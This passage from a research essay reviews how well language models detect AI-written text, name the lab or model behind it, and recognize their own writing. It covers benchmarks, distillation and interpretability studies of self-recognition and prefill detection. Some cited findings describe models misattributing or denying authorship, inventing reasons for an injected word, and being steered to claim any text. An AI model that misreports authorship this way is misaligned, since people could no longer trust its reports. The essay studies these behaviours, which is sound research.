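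Accuracy on the prose label, the one that matters for recognizing a model's writing, rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Across the 61 models scored on Epoch's Capabilities Index, accuracy on both labels correlated with general capability at 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

A newer model doesn't always score higher. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, scored 83%, slightly less than GPT-6 Astra. That difference may mean little, because a quarter of the score depends on only 50 documents, which combine AI ideas with human prose, and each mistake on these lowers a model's score by half a point.

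The full prompt improved accuracy only slightly on prose but much more on ideas. On a separate set of about 5,500 documents, GPT-6.1 Sol labelled the prose correctly 88.3% of the time with only a bare question and 89.8% with the full prompt. For ideas, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 97.0%. A person who simply asks a current model whether AI wrote something therefore gets nearly the same accuracy on prose as they would with the full prompt.

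### False accusations and edited text

A teacher or a prize jury cares most about false positives. Desai and colleagues ran ten of the models on a larger collection of 36,427 documents from 24 datasets, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Of the 9,687 English texts that people had almost certainly written, Pangram 4.1 flagged none as machine-written and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each flagged about 0.1%, or roughly ten texts. The cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged 2.15%, or more than 200.

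Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each detected about 97% of the texts for which AI had supplied both the ideas and the prose. Pangram Labs employs one of the paper's authors and gave the project free credits, but the finding that general-purpose models match its product does not favor the company.

These rates apply to English. The researchers excluded other languages from the false-positive test because they suspected that some of the supposedly human texts involved machine translation. The rates may also be higher on new writing. Among 812 news articles from November 2026 that Pangram classified as human, the strongest models flagged between 0.5% and 5% as machine-written. Nobody knows how many of those were mistakes, since Pangram's classification was the only reference and it could have missed articles by models too new for it to detect.

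The prompted models did worst on prose that AI had written or edited around a person's ideas. Among the 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly labeled this kind of prose as AI-written 81% of the time, compared with 96.5% when the ideas also came from AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 62% on the same kind of prose, and ProseLens, a detector trained for the task, scored 48%.

Part of this weakness comes from the labels. The benchmark counts any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, and in the lightest edits from one dataset, the model had changed a median of only 2% of the words. Almost all the evidence in such a text suggests a human author, so a reader who calls it human is arguably right. Pangram counts a text as AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing, so the researchers didn't score it on these cases. For someone trying to find a predecessor's writing, heavily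 rewritten text matters more than text with minor corrections, and an average over both doesn't show how well a model does on either.

The models could also have taken a shortcut by looking at dates, since a text from 2015 can't be ChatGPT's work. Claude Opus 5.5 used this argument in 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts. On texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35% when it made the argument. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, the strongest models changed at most four verdicts on prose or on ideas, no more than when they read the same text twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash switched 29 of its verdicts on ideas to "AI".

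### Does an older generator make it easier?

Desai and colleagues don't break these results down by the age or capability of the generator, so there is no modern counterpart to the Grover table. However, the AI texts in the test collection come mostly from datasets published between 2024 and 2026, before the strongest detectors came out. Gemini 4 Carbon catches 97% of more than 16,000 such texts, most of them written by models older than itself, though often from other developers.

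The researchers also tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 recent stories, 100 of which the two models had written themselves, so these generators were as capable as the detectors. Opus labelled the prose correctly 98.7% of the time, compared with 99.2% on the older fiction in the main collection. Sol's accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.1%. If weaker generators are still easier to detect, as they were for Grover, the difference in accuracy on fiction is now only a percentage point or two. It could not be much larger, because the detectors are already right about 98% of the time.

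Such a small difference is encouraging for detecting predecessors, but it counts somewhat against the theory that weak generators are easier to spot because they predict human writing badly. Today's strongest assistants predict human writing very well, yet other strong assistants still recognize their stories, probably because post-training gives assistants a style of their own.

### Capability or exposure

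A correlation of 0.94 doesn't establish that capability causes better detection, because newer models have also been trained on much more machine writing. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31% of the quality-filtered text on the web in August 2026, and consider exposure a plausible reason for the improvement. Exposure could also explain how a model with no examples in its prompt avoids the curvature test's mistake. The examples were in its training data, some of them with labels, since people often say online when a text came from ChatGPT. People also write about what gives AI away, and researchers had already described the signs that the models mention in their explanations, such as hedged claims and morals spelled out at the end of a story.

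Recent training data was clearly not enough by itself, because models that the same developer released within weeks of each other performed very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 came out 15 days apart and both ran at medium reasoning effort, but Opus got 81% and Haiku 54%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna, released 19 days apart, got 86% and 60%. Nemotron 3.5, an open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, got 35% in October 2026, well below models that were a year older. Differences in exposure may still explain part of these gaps. Developers don't publish their training data, so models from the same developer may have been trained on different text, and a small model may retain less of it.

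DeepSeek's V3 and R1 offer a closer comparison because the company built both on the same base model, so they share their pretraining. V3, which answers without reasoning first, got both labels right 28% of the time, while the May 2025 version of R1, a reasoning model, did so 38% of the time. Pretraining exposure can't explain the ten-point gap. R1's post-training might have included more machine-written text, but the simpler explanation is that R1 made better use of their shared pretraining data.

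The 200 recent stories show that a detector doesn't need exposure to the particular generator. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol recognized the stories as machine-written, even though they came out a week apart and so couldn't have had each other's published writing in their pretraining data. That data presumably did include a great deal of text by earlier models with similar styles. This resembles Grover's success with GPT-2, and suggests that exposure to machine writing in general helps a lot with detection, though not with identifying the exact model.

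Most plausibly, a model learns what machine writing is like through exposure to it, and greater capability helps the model apply that knowledge to a new text. Measuring the two contributions would require training the same model with and without machine writing in its web data, and repeating this at several sizes. The answer may not matter much for an ordinary predecessor, because its successor will usually have both advantages. It would matter for a model with an unusual style whose writing never reached the web, such as an experimental system that a developer used only internally. Even a far more capable successor could lack the examples it needs to recognize that system's habits as signs of its writing.

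## Naming the model that wrote a text

Premise 3 is that a reader who notices something distinctive about a text knows which source produced it. A new model can detect machine writing with only a general idea of what it looks like, but to name a predecessor, it must have learned that particular model's writing habits and connected them with the model's name.

The attribution test by Desai and colleagues covered 34 models that 11 labs released between September 2024 and October 2026. All 34 wrote from the same 75 prompts, producing 2,542 texts, mostly between 600 and 2,700 words long. Five recent models then read one text at a time and tried to identify its source without examples, tools or a list of candidates. The table shows how often they named the right lab, model family and exact model.

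| Reader | Lab, for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google texts | Lab, for all other texts | Lab, overall | Family, overall | Exact model, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

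### The lab is easier than the model

Fable 5.2 misidentified the lab for only two of 973 texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In their explanations, the three best readers cited much the same signs for each lab. They associated GPT with hedged claims, aphorisms and a missing comma before "and". They associated Claude with dry wit, quiet endings and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with stacked adjectives, clichés and a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks.

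A lab's models seem to keep similar writing habits from one version to the next. Opus 5.5 could name the labs behind GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, although both came out after it. This similarity also makes it harder to tell which version wrote a text. When the readers got the version wrong, they tended to name an older model from the same lab.

Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of the texts by models from before mid-2025, but for only one of the 1,792 texts by models from 2026. Its overall rate of 10.7% implies that it did so for about a quarter of the texts by the seven models from the second half of 2025. Opus 5.5 showed the same pattern, naming the exact model for about half of the texts by the three oldest models and none of those by the 2026 models.

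Fable named the right lab for about 69% of the texts by the three oldest models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Cohere's Command A. When it got the lab right, it nearly always got the exact model right too. It attributed every text by its recent predecessors Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 to Anthropic, but gave the right version for at most one of them.

This is the closest available result on whether a model can recognize its predecessors, but all four Claude models in the test came out in 2026, so it doesn't show that a current Claude can name a Claude model from 2024. That seems likely, given how well Fable recognized three old models from other labs. However, the best readers had no advantage with texts from their own lab's models. Opus 5.5 correctly named the lab for 95.7% of Claude texts, compared with 97.7% of OpenAI's and 99.7% of Google's.

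The readers' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether they have named the right version. Desai and colleagues asked the readers how confident they were in their full answer, including the version. Gemini 4 Argon gave a usable answer for 972 texts by the three big labs, and it stated a confidence of 90% or more for 650 of them. Yet it named the exact model for only about 180 of the 2,542 texts in the whole test. Someone who asks which model wrote a text may therefore get a precise, confident answer that is right only about the lab.

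### How accuracy varies with release date

Even the lab is hard to name when a smaller lab's model wrote the text, and accuracy depends heavily on when that model was released. The table shows how often the three best readers named the right lab for models from Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and DeepSeek.

| Generator | Released | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 86.7% | 61.3% | 49.3% |
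| Qwen3 235B | July 2025 | 80.0% | 53.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | April 2026 | 89.3% | 68.0% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | September 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 57.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 93.3% | 50.7% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 77.3% | 29.3% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 66.7% | 58.7% | 30.7% |
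| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 14.7% | 9.3% | 0% |

Accuracy drops sharply between models released in April 2026 and those released in July 2026, rather than declining steadily with newer models. Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff, June 2026, falls between those dates. Fable named the right lab for at least 57% of the texts by each model in the table released before the cutoff, and for at most 15% of the texts by each model released after it.

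The cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because Fable also named the right lab for every text by GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which all came out after June. A reader can evidently identify an unfamiliar model's lab if the model writes like the lab's earlier ones, which the newest Kimi and Qwen models apparently don't.

Fable couldn't reliably name the exact model even when it had come out before the cutoff. Kimi K2.5 had been public for about five months by June 2026, and Fable usually recognized its texts as Moonshot's work but hardly ever as K2.5's. It takes time for a model's writing to spread across the web and for people to describe it and label examples. Even an earlier release doesn't guarantee that Fable will recognize the lab. It named Cohere for only 21% of the texts by Command A, from March 2025, and Zhipu for only 5% of those by GLM-4.5, from July 2025. Desai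 and colleagues note that the three big labs' advantage is consistent with their larger market share, which would put more of their models' writing online.

### Capability, exposure or similarity

General capability is not enough for attribution, since a model can be good at detecting AI prose and still often name the wrong lab. GPT-6.1 Sol is about as good as Opus 5.5 at telling AI prose from human prose, but it named the right lab for only 59% of the texts from the big three labs, compared with 98% for Opus. Sol answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for 93% of all the texts.

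Capability might explain part of the difference between the readers. It can't easily explain why the same reader names the exact model for 64% of the texts by old models and almost none by new ones. The old models' weakness could make their texts easier to identify, but that doesn't explain why Fable recognized the lab behind its recent predecessors every time and still gave the wrong version. That pattern is much easier to explain if Fable had seen plenty of writing labelled as coming from older Claude models and very little labelled as coming from the latest ones.

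*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) comes closer to separating the two causes because it varied the number of examples while keeping the reader the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analysed the same political statements under the same instructions. Sonnet 4.6 then had to identify which of the four had written each analysis. It was right 70% of the time without examples and 99.6% of the time with 40 labelled ones, compared with 25% for random guessing.

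A much smaller model could learn the task too. Dietrich trained T5-base, which has 220 million parameters, on about 1,100 analyses, and it reached a macro F1 of 0.98 on analyses of new statements. It also had to handle a fifth category for other models. But Llama-3.3-70B, given the same kind of labelled examples as Sonnet, was right only 39% of the time, so a model also needs some ability to use such examples. The task was unusually easy in one respect, since the rigid format encouraged stock phrases, such as "not verifiable as stated", which GPT-5.2 kept writing.

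Desai and colleagues found a similar interaction when they asked models to name human authors. Fable 5.2 identified the authors of 2% of comments by Reddit users who had been inactive in a forum over the previous year, and 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts and comments there. For accounts that Fable rated as slightly familiar, raising its reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its accuracy from 8% to around 40%. For unfamiliar accounts, its accuracy was only 8% even at maximum effort. More reasoning seems to help mainly when the model already partly remembers the author.

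The rival explanation is that recent models write more alike. Clark and colleagues (2026), whom Desai and colleagues cite, found that recent models from several labs share an information-dense style. If models are converging, a reader could be unable to tell them apart even after seeing plenty of each one's writing.

To check this, Desai and colleagues compared the models' writing using Burrows' Delta, a standard measure in authorship studies. They counted the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting, then expressed each count in standard deviations from the mean. The distance between two writers is the average difference across these features. In stories, news and opinion pieces, every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own lab, so convergence hasn't erased the differences between the big labs.

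Similarity may still have made versions from one lab hard to separate. But a reader that knew the names of ten Claude models and couldn't tell their writing apart would still pick the right name about one time in ten. Fable was right once in 1,792 texts, which suggests that it hardly ever considered the right name. Similarity may limit how well a reader with better knowledge could do, but the readers in this test were far below that limit.

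A model may therefore have learned a lot about an old predecessor but very little about its immediate one. Premise 3 is most plausible for predecessors that were public, popular and released long enough ago, regardless of the capability gap.

### Classifiers with examples

A developer can make up for missing exposure by generating labelled text with the old model and training a classifier on it. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested a very simple version of this method in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. They collected answers to 799 mostly open-ended English prompts from one model in each of eight families, then trained a logistic regression, which gives each feature of a text a weight for each candidate model. The features covered layout, grammar, words and short strings of letters. They also included an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning.

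The classifier named the right model 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It still reached 80% using only words and strings of letters, so it didn't depend much on headings or bullet points. Having another language model paraphrase each answer reduced its accuracy to 72%. Also cutting words from both ends and removing the formatting, capital letters and punctuation reduced it to 56%.

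The type of writing affected accuracy more than paraphrasing did. On prompts from a source the classifier hadn't trained on, it named the right model for 95% of arguments and pieces of advice and 88% of creative texts, but only 36% of rewrites and 39% of texts that combined given sources. In the last two tasks, the prompt fixes much of the content and wording, so the model's own habits have less effect on the text. Even with plenty of examples, a developer would struggle to identify an old model that mostly edited other people's drafts.

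Related models are also hard to tell apart with examples. Accuracy on pairs of Llama models ranged from 61% to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 66% for Llama 3.1 70B and its successor Llama 3.3 70B, which are the same size. This somewhat supports the similarity explanation, although a more powerful classifier might do better.

Even 66% accuracy could be useful to someone with many texts from one source. If the errors on different texts were independent, a majority vote over 25 texts would be right about 95% of the time. However, the classifier needs a list of candidate models and always picks one of them, even if a model outside the list wrote the text.

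Training a new classifier for every release is expensive, so Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, asked whether a classifier trained on text from an old version of a model would recognize text from later versions. Their method, ATLAS, starts with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and makes five lightly adapted copies, each trained to predict text from one family (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama). To attribute a text, it compares the probabilities that the copies assign to each token. This approximates the likelihood comparison of the ideal test, using an adapted copy in place of each source.

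One unusual token could dominate such a comparison, so ATLAS limits each token's influence. In the basic version, family k's score on a token is

r(k) = product over every other family j of min(p(k)/p(j), 1)

where p(k) is the probability that family k's copy gives the token. A family scores 1 on a token if no other copy found it more probable, and less otherwise. ATLAS averages the scores over the text, along with several softened versions of them, and picks the family with the highest average.

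Suppose there are only two families, Claude and GPT, and a text of six tokens. One token is 100 times as probable under the Claude copy, and each of the other five is twice as probable under the GPT copy. Multiplying the probabilities favors Claude by 100 to 32, entirely because of the one token. With the basic score, Claude averages (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6, or about 0.58, and GPT averages (0.01 + 5 × 1)/6, or about 0.84, so the text is attributed to GPT.

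Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on text from one version of each model family and tested it on text from three later versions. For Claude, they trained it on Opus 4.6 and tested it on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Test texts | ATLAS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions and types of text as in training | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| New types of text and a new prompt style | 98.0% | 95.3% |
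| Later versions | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| Both changes | 74.3% | 65.3% |

A change of version therefore hurt performance more than a change of subject and prompt. This is fairly encouraging for recognizing predecessors, because a developer that still has the old model can train on outputs from that exact version, as in the first row. However, ATLAS identifies only the model family, so identifying the version would require a separate test.

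The experiment also shows that attribution depends little on the reader being stronger than the writer. Qwen2.5-7B is far weaker than Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Terra, but with examples from older models in their families, it could attribute most of their texts. Greater capability did help. Among versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, larger ones generally did better, especially on texts from later model versions and on new types of text. But Qwen2.5-7B had examples to work from, which most of the frontier models in the test by Desai and colleagues lacked.

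### When a student writes like its teacher

In distillation, a model trained on another model's outputs may pick up that model's style, which can mislead even a reader who knows both labs well.

Kimi K3, which the best readers almost always took for Claude, is the clearest case. Fable 5.2 could recognize earlier Moonshot models: it named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6. It never named Moonshot for K3, which came three months later. In their explanations, all three of the best readers mentioned the same dry wit in K3's texts as in Claude's, and Gemini 4 Argon mentioned the spaced dashes and the asides in parentheses. The readers mentioned these traits far less often for earlier Kimi models.

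The timing also fits. Desai and colleagues cite US agencies, which said in an advisory that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic, which reported that Moonshot ran a campaign to extract Claude's outputs between May and July 2026. K3 came out in July. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which the same readers also attribute almost entirely to Claude, came out in August, after a similar campaign that Anthropic dates to June and July.

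However, a wrong answer of "Claude" doesn't by itself indicate distillation, because a model may also give it when it doesn't know the true author. Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed about 90% of the texts by the original Kimi K2 to Claude, but found far fewer of Claude's traits in them. They seem to have named a familiar lab because they didn't know K2, while Fable recognized more than half of K2's texts as Moonshot's.

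To test this resemblance, Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on texts from only GPT, Claude and Gemini, then applied it to six student models whose developers had disclosed the teacher. ATLAS attributed between 63% and 94% of each student's texts to the true teacher's family. These students included two taught by GPT, one built on a Qwen model and the other on a Llama model, so the teacher's style carried over to other companies' models.

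They then tried models with no disclosed teacher, and ATLAS attributed 85% of the texts by Kimi K2.6 to Claude. Fable 5.2 had attributed 77% of that model's texts to Moonshot, but ATLAS had no copy for Moonshot, so it could only report which of three families K2.6 resembled most. Both results can be right if K2.6 writes somewhat like Claude but a model familiar with Moonshot's models can still tell the two apart.

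These errors make a positive answer less useful than the accuracy figures suggest. Fable 5.2 missed almost no Claude texts, but it was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% of the time when it named OpenAI. These rates would be higher on a collection with fewer texts from smaller labs, which supplied 21 of the 34 models here. Still, a company that used Fable to search for its old model's writing could also collect a lot of text by other companies' models.

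Seeing examples of a student model's writing should help a reader distinguish it from the writing of the teacher model it was trained to imitate. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers on three teacher-student pairs, and the classifiers told the two models apart 75%, 78% and 99.6% of the time. Even a student trained to imitate a teacher develops its own writing patterns, but a reader must have seen the student's writing to recognize those patterns as the student's.

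## Recognizing one's own writing

A reader usually needs labelled examples of a model's writing before it can identify that model as the author. A model might be able to recognize its own writing without them, because post-training trains it to write in a particular voice before any text in that voice has been published. If so, this ability might partly extend to the writing of its predecessors, which often have a similar voice.

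A model learns in training how its answers usually sound, so it might recognize its own text by style. It might also recognize the text by its high probability, since a model assigns high probabilities to words it would have chosen itself. Within a single conversation, it could even compare a reply with what it had been about to generate.

If a model's style is similar to its predecessor's, it may mistake the predecessor's text for its own. It would presumably find that text gradually more surprising as the two models diverge. The intention behind a reply belongs to the model that wrote it, so a successor could at most notice that it would have replied differently.

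### Conflicting tests from 2024

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize 2,000 news articles. They showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person and asked which it had written. They asked twice, swapping the order, because models tend to favor one position. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. All three models were most accurate when the other summary was by a person, and Llama 2 couldn't tell its own summaries from GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's.

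GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of Llama 2, a weaker model from another company, no more easily than from those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, so the wider capability gap didn't make recognition easier. Every model did worse when shown one summary at a time. Only GPT-4 could then tell authors apart to any real degree, but it denied writing almost every summary, including its own. Panickssery and colleagues also mention an earlier test on ten-sentence fables, by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 and GPT-4 scored below 50%.

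*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov et al., 2024) adapted the security questions used in identity checks. Ten models wrote questions whose answers should help them recognize themselves. Many of the questions called for an arbitrary choice, such as inventing a being with three unusual powers. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each then had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

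When asked which answer it had written, Claude 3 Opus picked its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time. GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time, well below chance, so it could evidently tell the answers apart but usually claimed the wrong one. Most models ranked the answers in roughly the same order, and the order hardly changed when Davidson and colleagues asked which answer the models preferred. The researchers concluded that the models were choosing the best answer, whoever had written it.

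A model that tends to claim the better answer as its own would score well in a test against its predecessor. If its answers are usually better, it can pick them out by quality alone, without recognizing its own writing. A fair test would have to match the answers for quality, or include a stronger rival whose answers the model would wrongly claim if it were judging by quality.

Length can mislead a test in the same way. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested whether that model could tell its own writing from text by people and by several other models, including two from the older Llama 2 family. At first it did surprisingly well, but it was relying on length, because its texts were often longer than the others. When the researchers trimmed every text to the same length, the model lost most or all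 of its ability to tell its writing from other models'. It could still tell its writing from human writing and from text by its own base model, which sometimes breaks down into nonsense.

Shown one text at a time, the base model did no better than guessing even when it only had to tell its own writing from human text, while the post-trained version was right 52% to 66% of the time, depending on the type of text. Both versions share the same pretraining, so the post-trained one probably learned its own style afterwards. The base model's answers did vary with length for some of the untrimmed texts, but it wrongly attributed the longer ones to someone else. The post-trained model got the direction right, so Ackerman and Panickssery point out that its use of length may have been a form of self-knowledge.

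In all four datasets, the model's own text had a lower perplexity than human text. Yet its answers about which text it had written barely followed perplexity, with correlations of at most 0.16. In most cases, it would have done better by claiming the lower-perplexity text as its own.

### Ten models in 2025

*Know Thyself?* tested newer models on longer texts. Ten models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote a tenth of the texts in two collections of stories, explanations and essays. The texts were about 100 words long in one collection and about 500 in the other. Each model then classified every text as its own or not.

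The models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts, where always answering "no" would have scored 90%. They averaged only 72% on the long texts, although longer texts contain more evidence. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never labeled a text as their own. GLM labeled nearly half of all the texts as its own, most of them wrongly.

When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. Judging by their explanations, this may be because several models associated good writing with the best-known developers, much like the models Davidson and colleagues tested.

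GPT-5 gave two other reasons. In one explanation, it leaned toward "no" because claiming a text without certainty seemed unwise. In another, it ruled out GPT-5 as the author because GPT-5 "isn't released yet". Its training data ended almost a year before its release, so the data contained little or nothing about GPT-5. A new model in this position could easily attribute its own writing to its predecessor, whose name appears in its training data.

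### Certainty about the next word

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured recognition without asking a model anything. They used output entropy, which is a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Here p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and the sum runs over its whole vocabulary. The entropy is 0.69 nats if two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and 0.06 nats if one has 99% and the other 1%. Unlike perplexity, which depends on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually appear in the text, entropy depends only on how widely the model spreads its predictions at each point.

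Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. Web pages differ from chat replies in many ways, so a fairer comparison used only chat replies. Five post-trained models, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families, answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all five sets of answers as if they were the assistant's replies. Every model had a lower average entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. If one model's answers had just been more predictable, all five models would have had their lowest average entropy on those answers.

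The effect grew with model size. Models of about 2 billion parameters were no more certain about their own text than about other models' text, while at about 70 billion the difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats. This partly supports the idea that capability helps with recognition. However, the larger models were also reading text written by larger models, so the effect could come from better recognition, a more distinctive style, or both.

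Base models again showed no effect. G. and Lindsey followed OLMo 3, an open model with published snapshots, through post-training. After training on example responses, it was more certain about its own text only when that text appeared as the assistant's reply. After training on pairs of better and worse responses, it was more certain wherever the text appeared, and reinforcement learning then widened the difference. The first two stages didn't train OLMo on its own outputs, so a model apparently doesn't need to train on its own writing to become sensitive to it.

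Surprise seems to be part of the mechanism. When the next token in a text was less surprising than expected, the model became more certain about what would follow. Adding an internal pattern that represented high surprise raised the model's entropy, and adding one that represented low surprise lowered it.

All five models in the comparison came from different developers, so the comparison doesn't show how a model would respond to its predecessor's writing. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that four models acting as judges assigned to the answers they were grading, none of which they had written. On average, a judge gave each token about twice the probability when the answer came from a model in its own family. A predecessor's text may therefore be less predictable to a model than its own text, but more predictable than an unrelated model's.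 But the related models in that study belonged to the same generation as the judge, and the resemblance could well be weaker across generations.

### Remembering what one meant to say

Many systems allow prefilling, in which a user or developer writes the start of the assistant's reply and the model continues it. To detect prefilled text, a model would need at least a rough representation of what it had been about to generate.

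Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, could tell their own answers from substituted ones. Each model read a sentence and was asked for the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Opus 4.1 usually said it was an accident.

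Lindsey then repeated the test, but while the model was reading the sentence, he added the pattern of internal activity that normally goes with the word "bread". Opus 4.1 then accepted "bread" as intentional more often, and it sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the prefilled word had no such effect, so the model's answer depended on what it had represented internally before the word appeared, and not just on whether "bread" suited the sentence. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed this most clearly, though Lindsey stresses that such abilities are still highly unreliable.

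G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its reply with "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone had prefilled its answer. Across five such topics, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. When they replaced its stored internal record of the question with the record from a request to describe haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

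The replacement worked even when they made it after the model had finished the answer, just before it gave its verdict. They then split the effect into a part related to surprise and entropy and a part unrelated to either. The unrelated part alone was enough to change the verdict, while the related part had no effect. The model's explicit reports of prefilling therefore rely on a different mechanism from the drop in entropy, so a model could have one ability without the other.

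Neither ability would let a new model identify its predecessor's writing. If a developer switches to the new model halfway through a conversation, it may form its own ideas of how to answer the earlier questions and notice that the old replies don't match. But replies from a rival model or a person could give the same impression.

In practice, the new model may take a predecessor's outputs for its own if they appear as the assistant's messages. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) presented the same text as the assistant's, the user's or the system's message in a conversation. The model being tested had not necessarily written the text. Of 25 open models, 13 represented text in the assistant's position differently from the same text elsewhere, and seven of those also said that it was theirs. Qwen3.8-27B gave a probability of 0.77 that it had written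 a message in the assistant's position, and at most 0.07 for the other two positions.

Editing a few internal directions removed these claims in every model the researchers edited. The ability wasn't clearly related to scores on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, so more capable models weren't reliably better at it. A successor that treats messages this way would probably claim its predecessor's half of the conversation because of where it appears.

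### Why the answer and the signal differ

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, looked inside models for information that they fail to report. They showed three models of about 8 billion parameters one text at a time and asked each model whether it had written the text. The models were right 39%, 49% and 49% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then compared each model's internal state after reading a text with its typical states for its own texts and for other writers' texts. This comparison correctly identified whether the text was the model's own 83%, 66% and 88% of the time.

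However, the comparison used labelled examples, which the models didn't have when they answered. It shows that their internal states differ between the two kinds of text, but not that the models had identified which kind was their own. Given labelled examples, even the small T5-base could learn to tell authors apart, so some of the difference in internal states probably reflects ordinary sensitivity to style.

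A model's answer about authorship is also easy to shift. Ackerman and Panickssery found an internal direction in Llama 3 that tracked its judgments about authorship. By adding or subtracting it, they could make the model claim or deny authorship of nearly any text in their test, whoever had written it. A tendency to deny authorship, such as GPT-4's, could hide whatever the model had noticed about the text.

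*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct recognized its own one-sentence news summaries with high accuracy, giving a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written them and close to zero to having written human ones. But it was about as confident that it had written summaries by its own base model, and it gave only 0.05 to summaries it had written in the voice of a pirate. It seems to have been judging whether a text sounded like the default assistant, which is a good guide to authorship only when the other texts don't sound like that.

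Low surprise can't fully explain these answers either. The model correctly classified passages of Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as not its own, even though they were so familiar that it could predict almost every word. It must also have used some information about what the texts were.

The tests conflict mostly because they use different comparison texts and ask different questions. Models distinguish their own text from human text fairly well, because post-training gives them a style that people don't have. They are much worse at distinguishing it from other assistants' text, especially when the texts are similar in length and quality. Asking about a single text lowers their accuracy further, because they may tend to deny writing anything or to claim whatever sounds good. The probabilities they assign can still differ between their own text and everyone else's, so a developer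 would do better to measure those directly than to ask the model.

### Whether the access extends to predecessors

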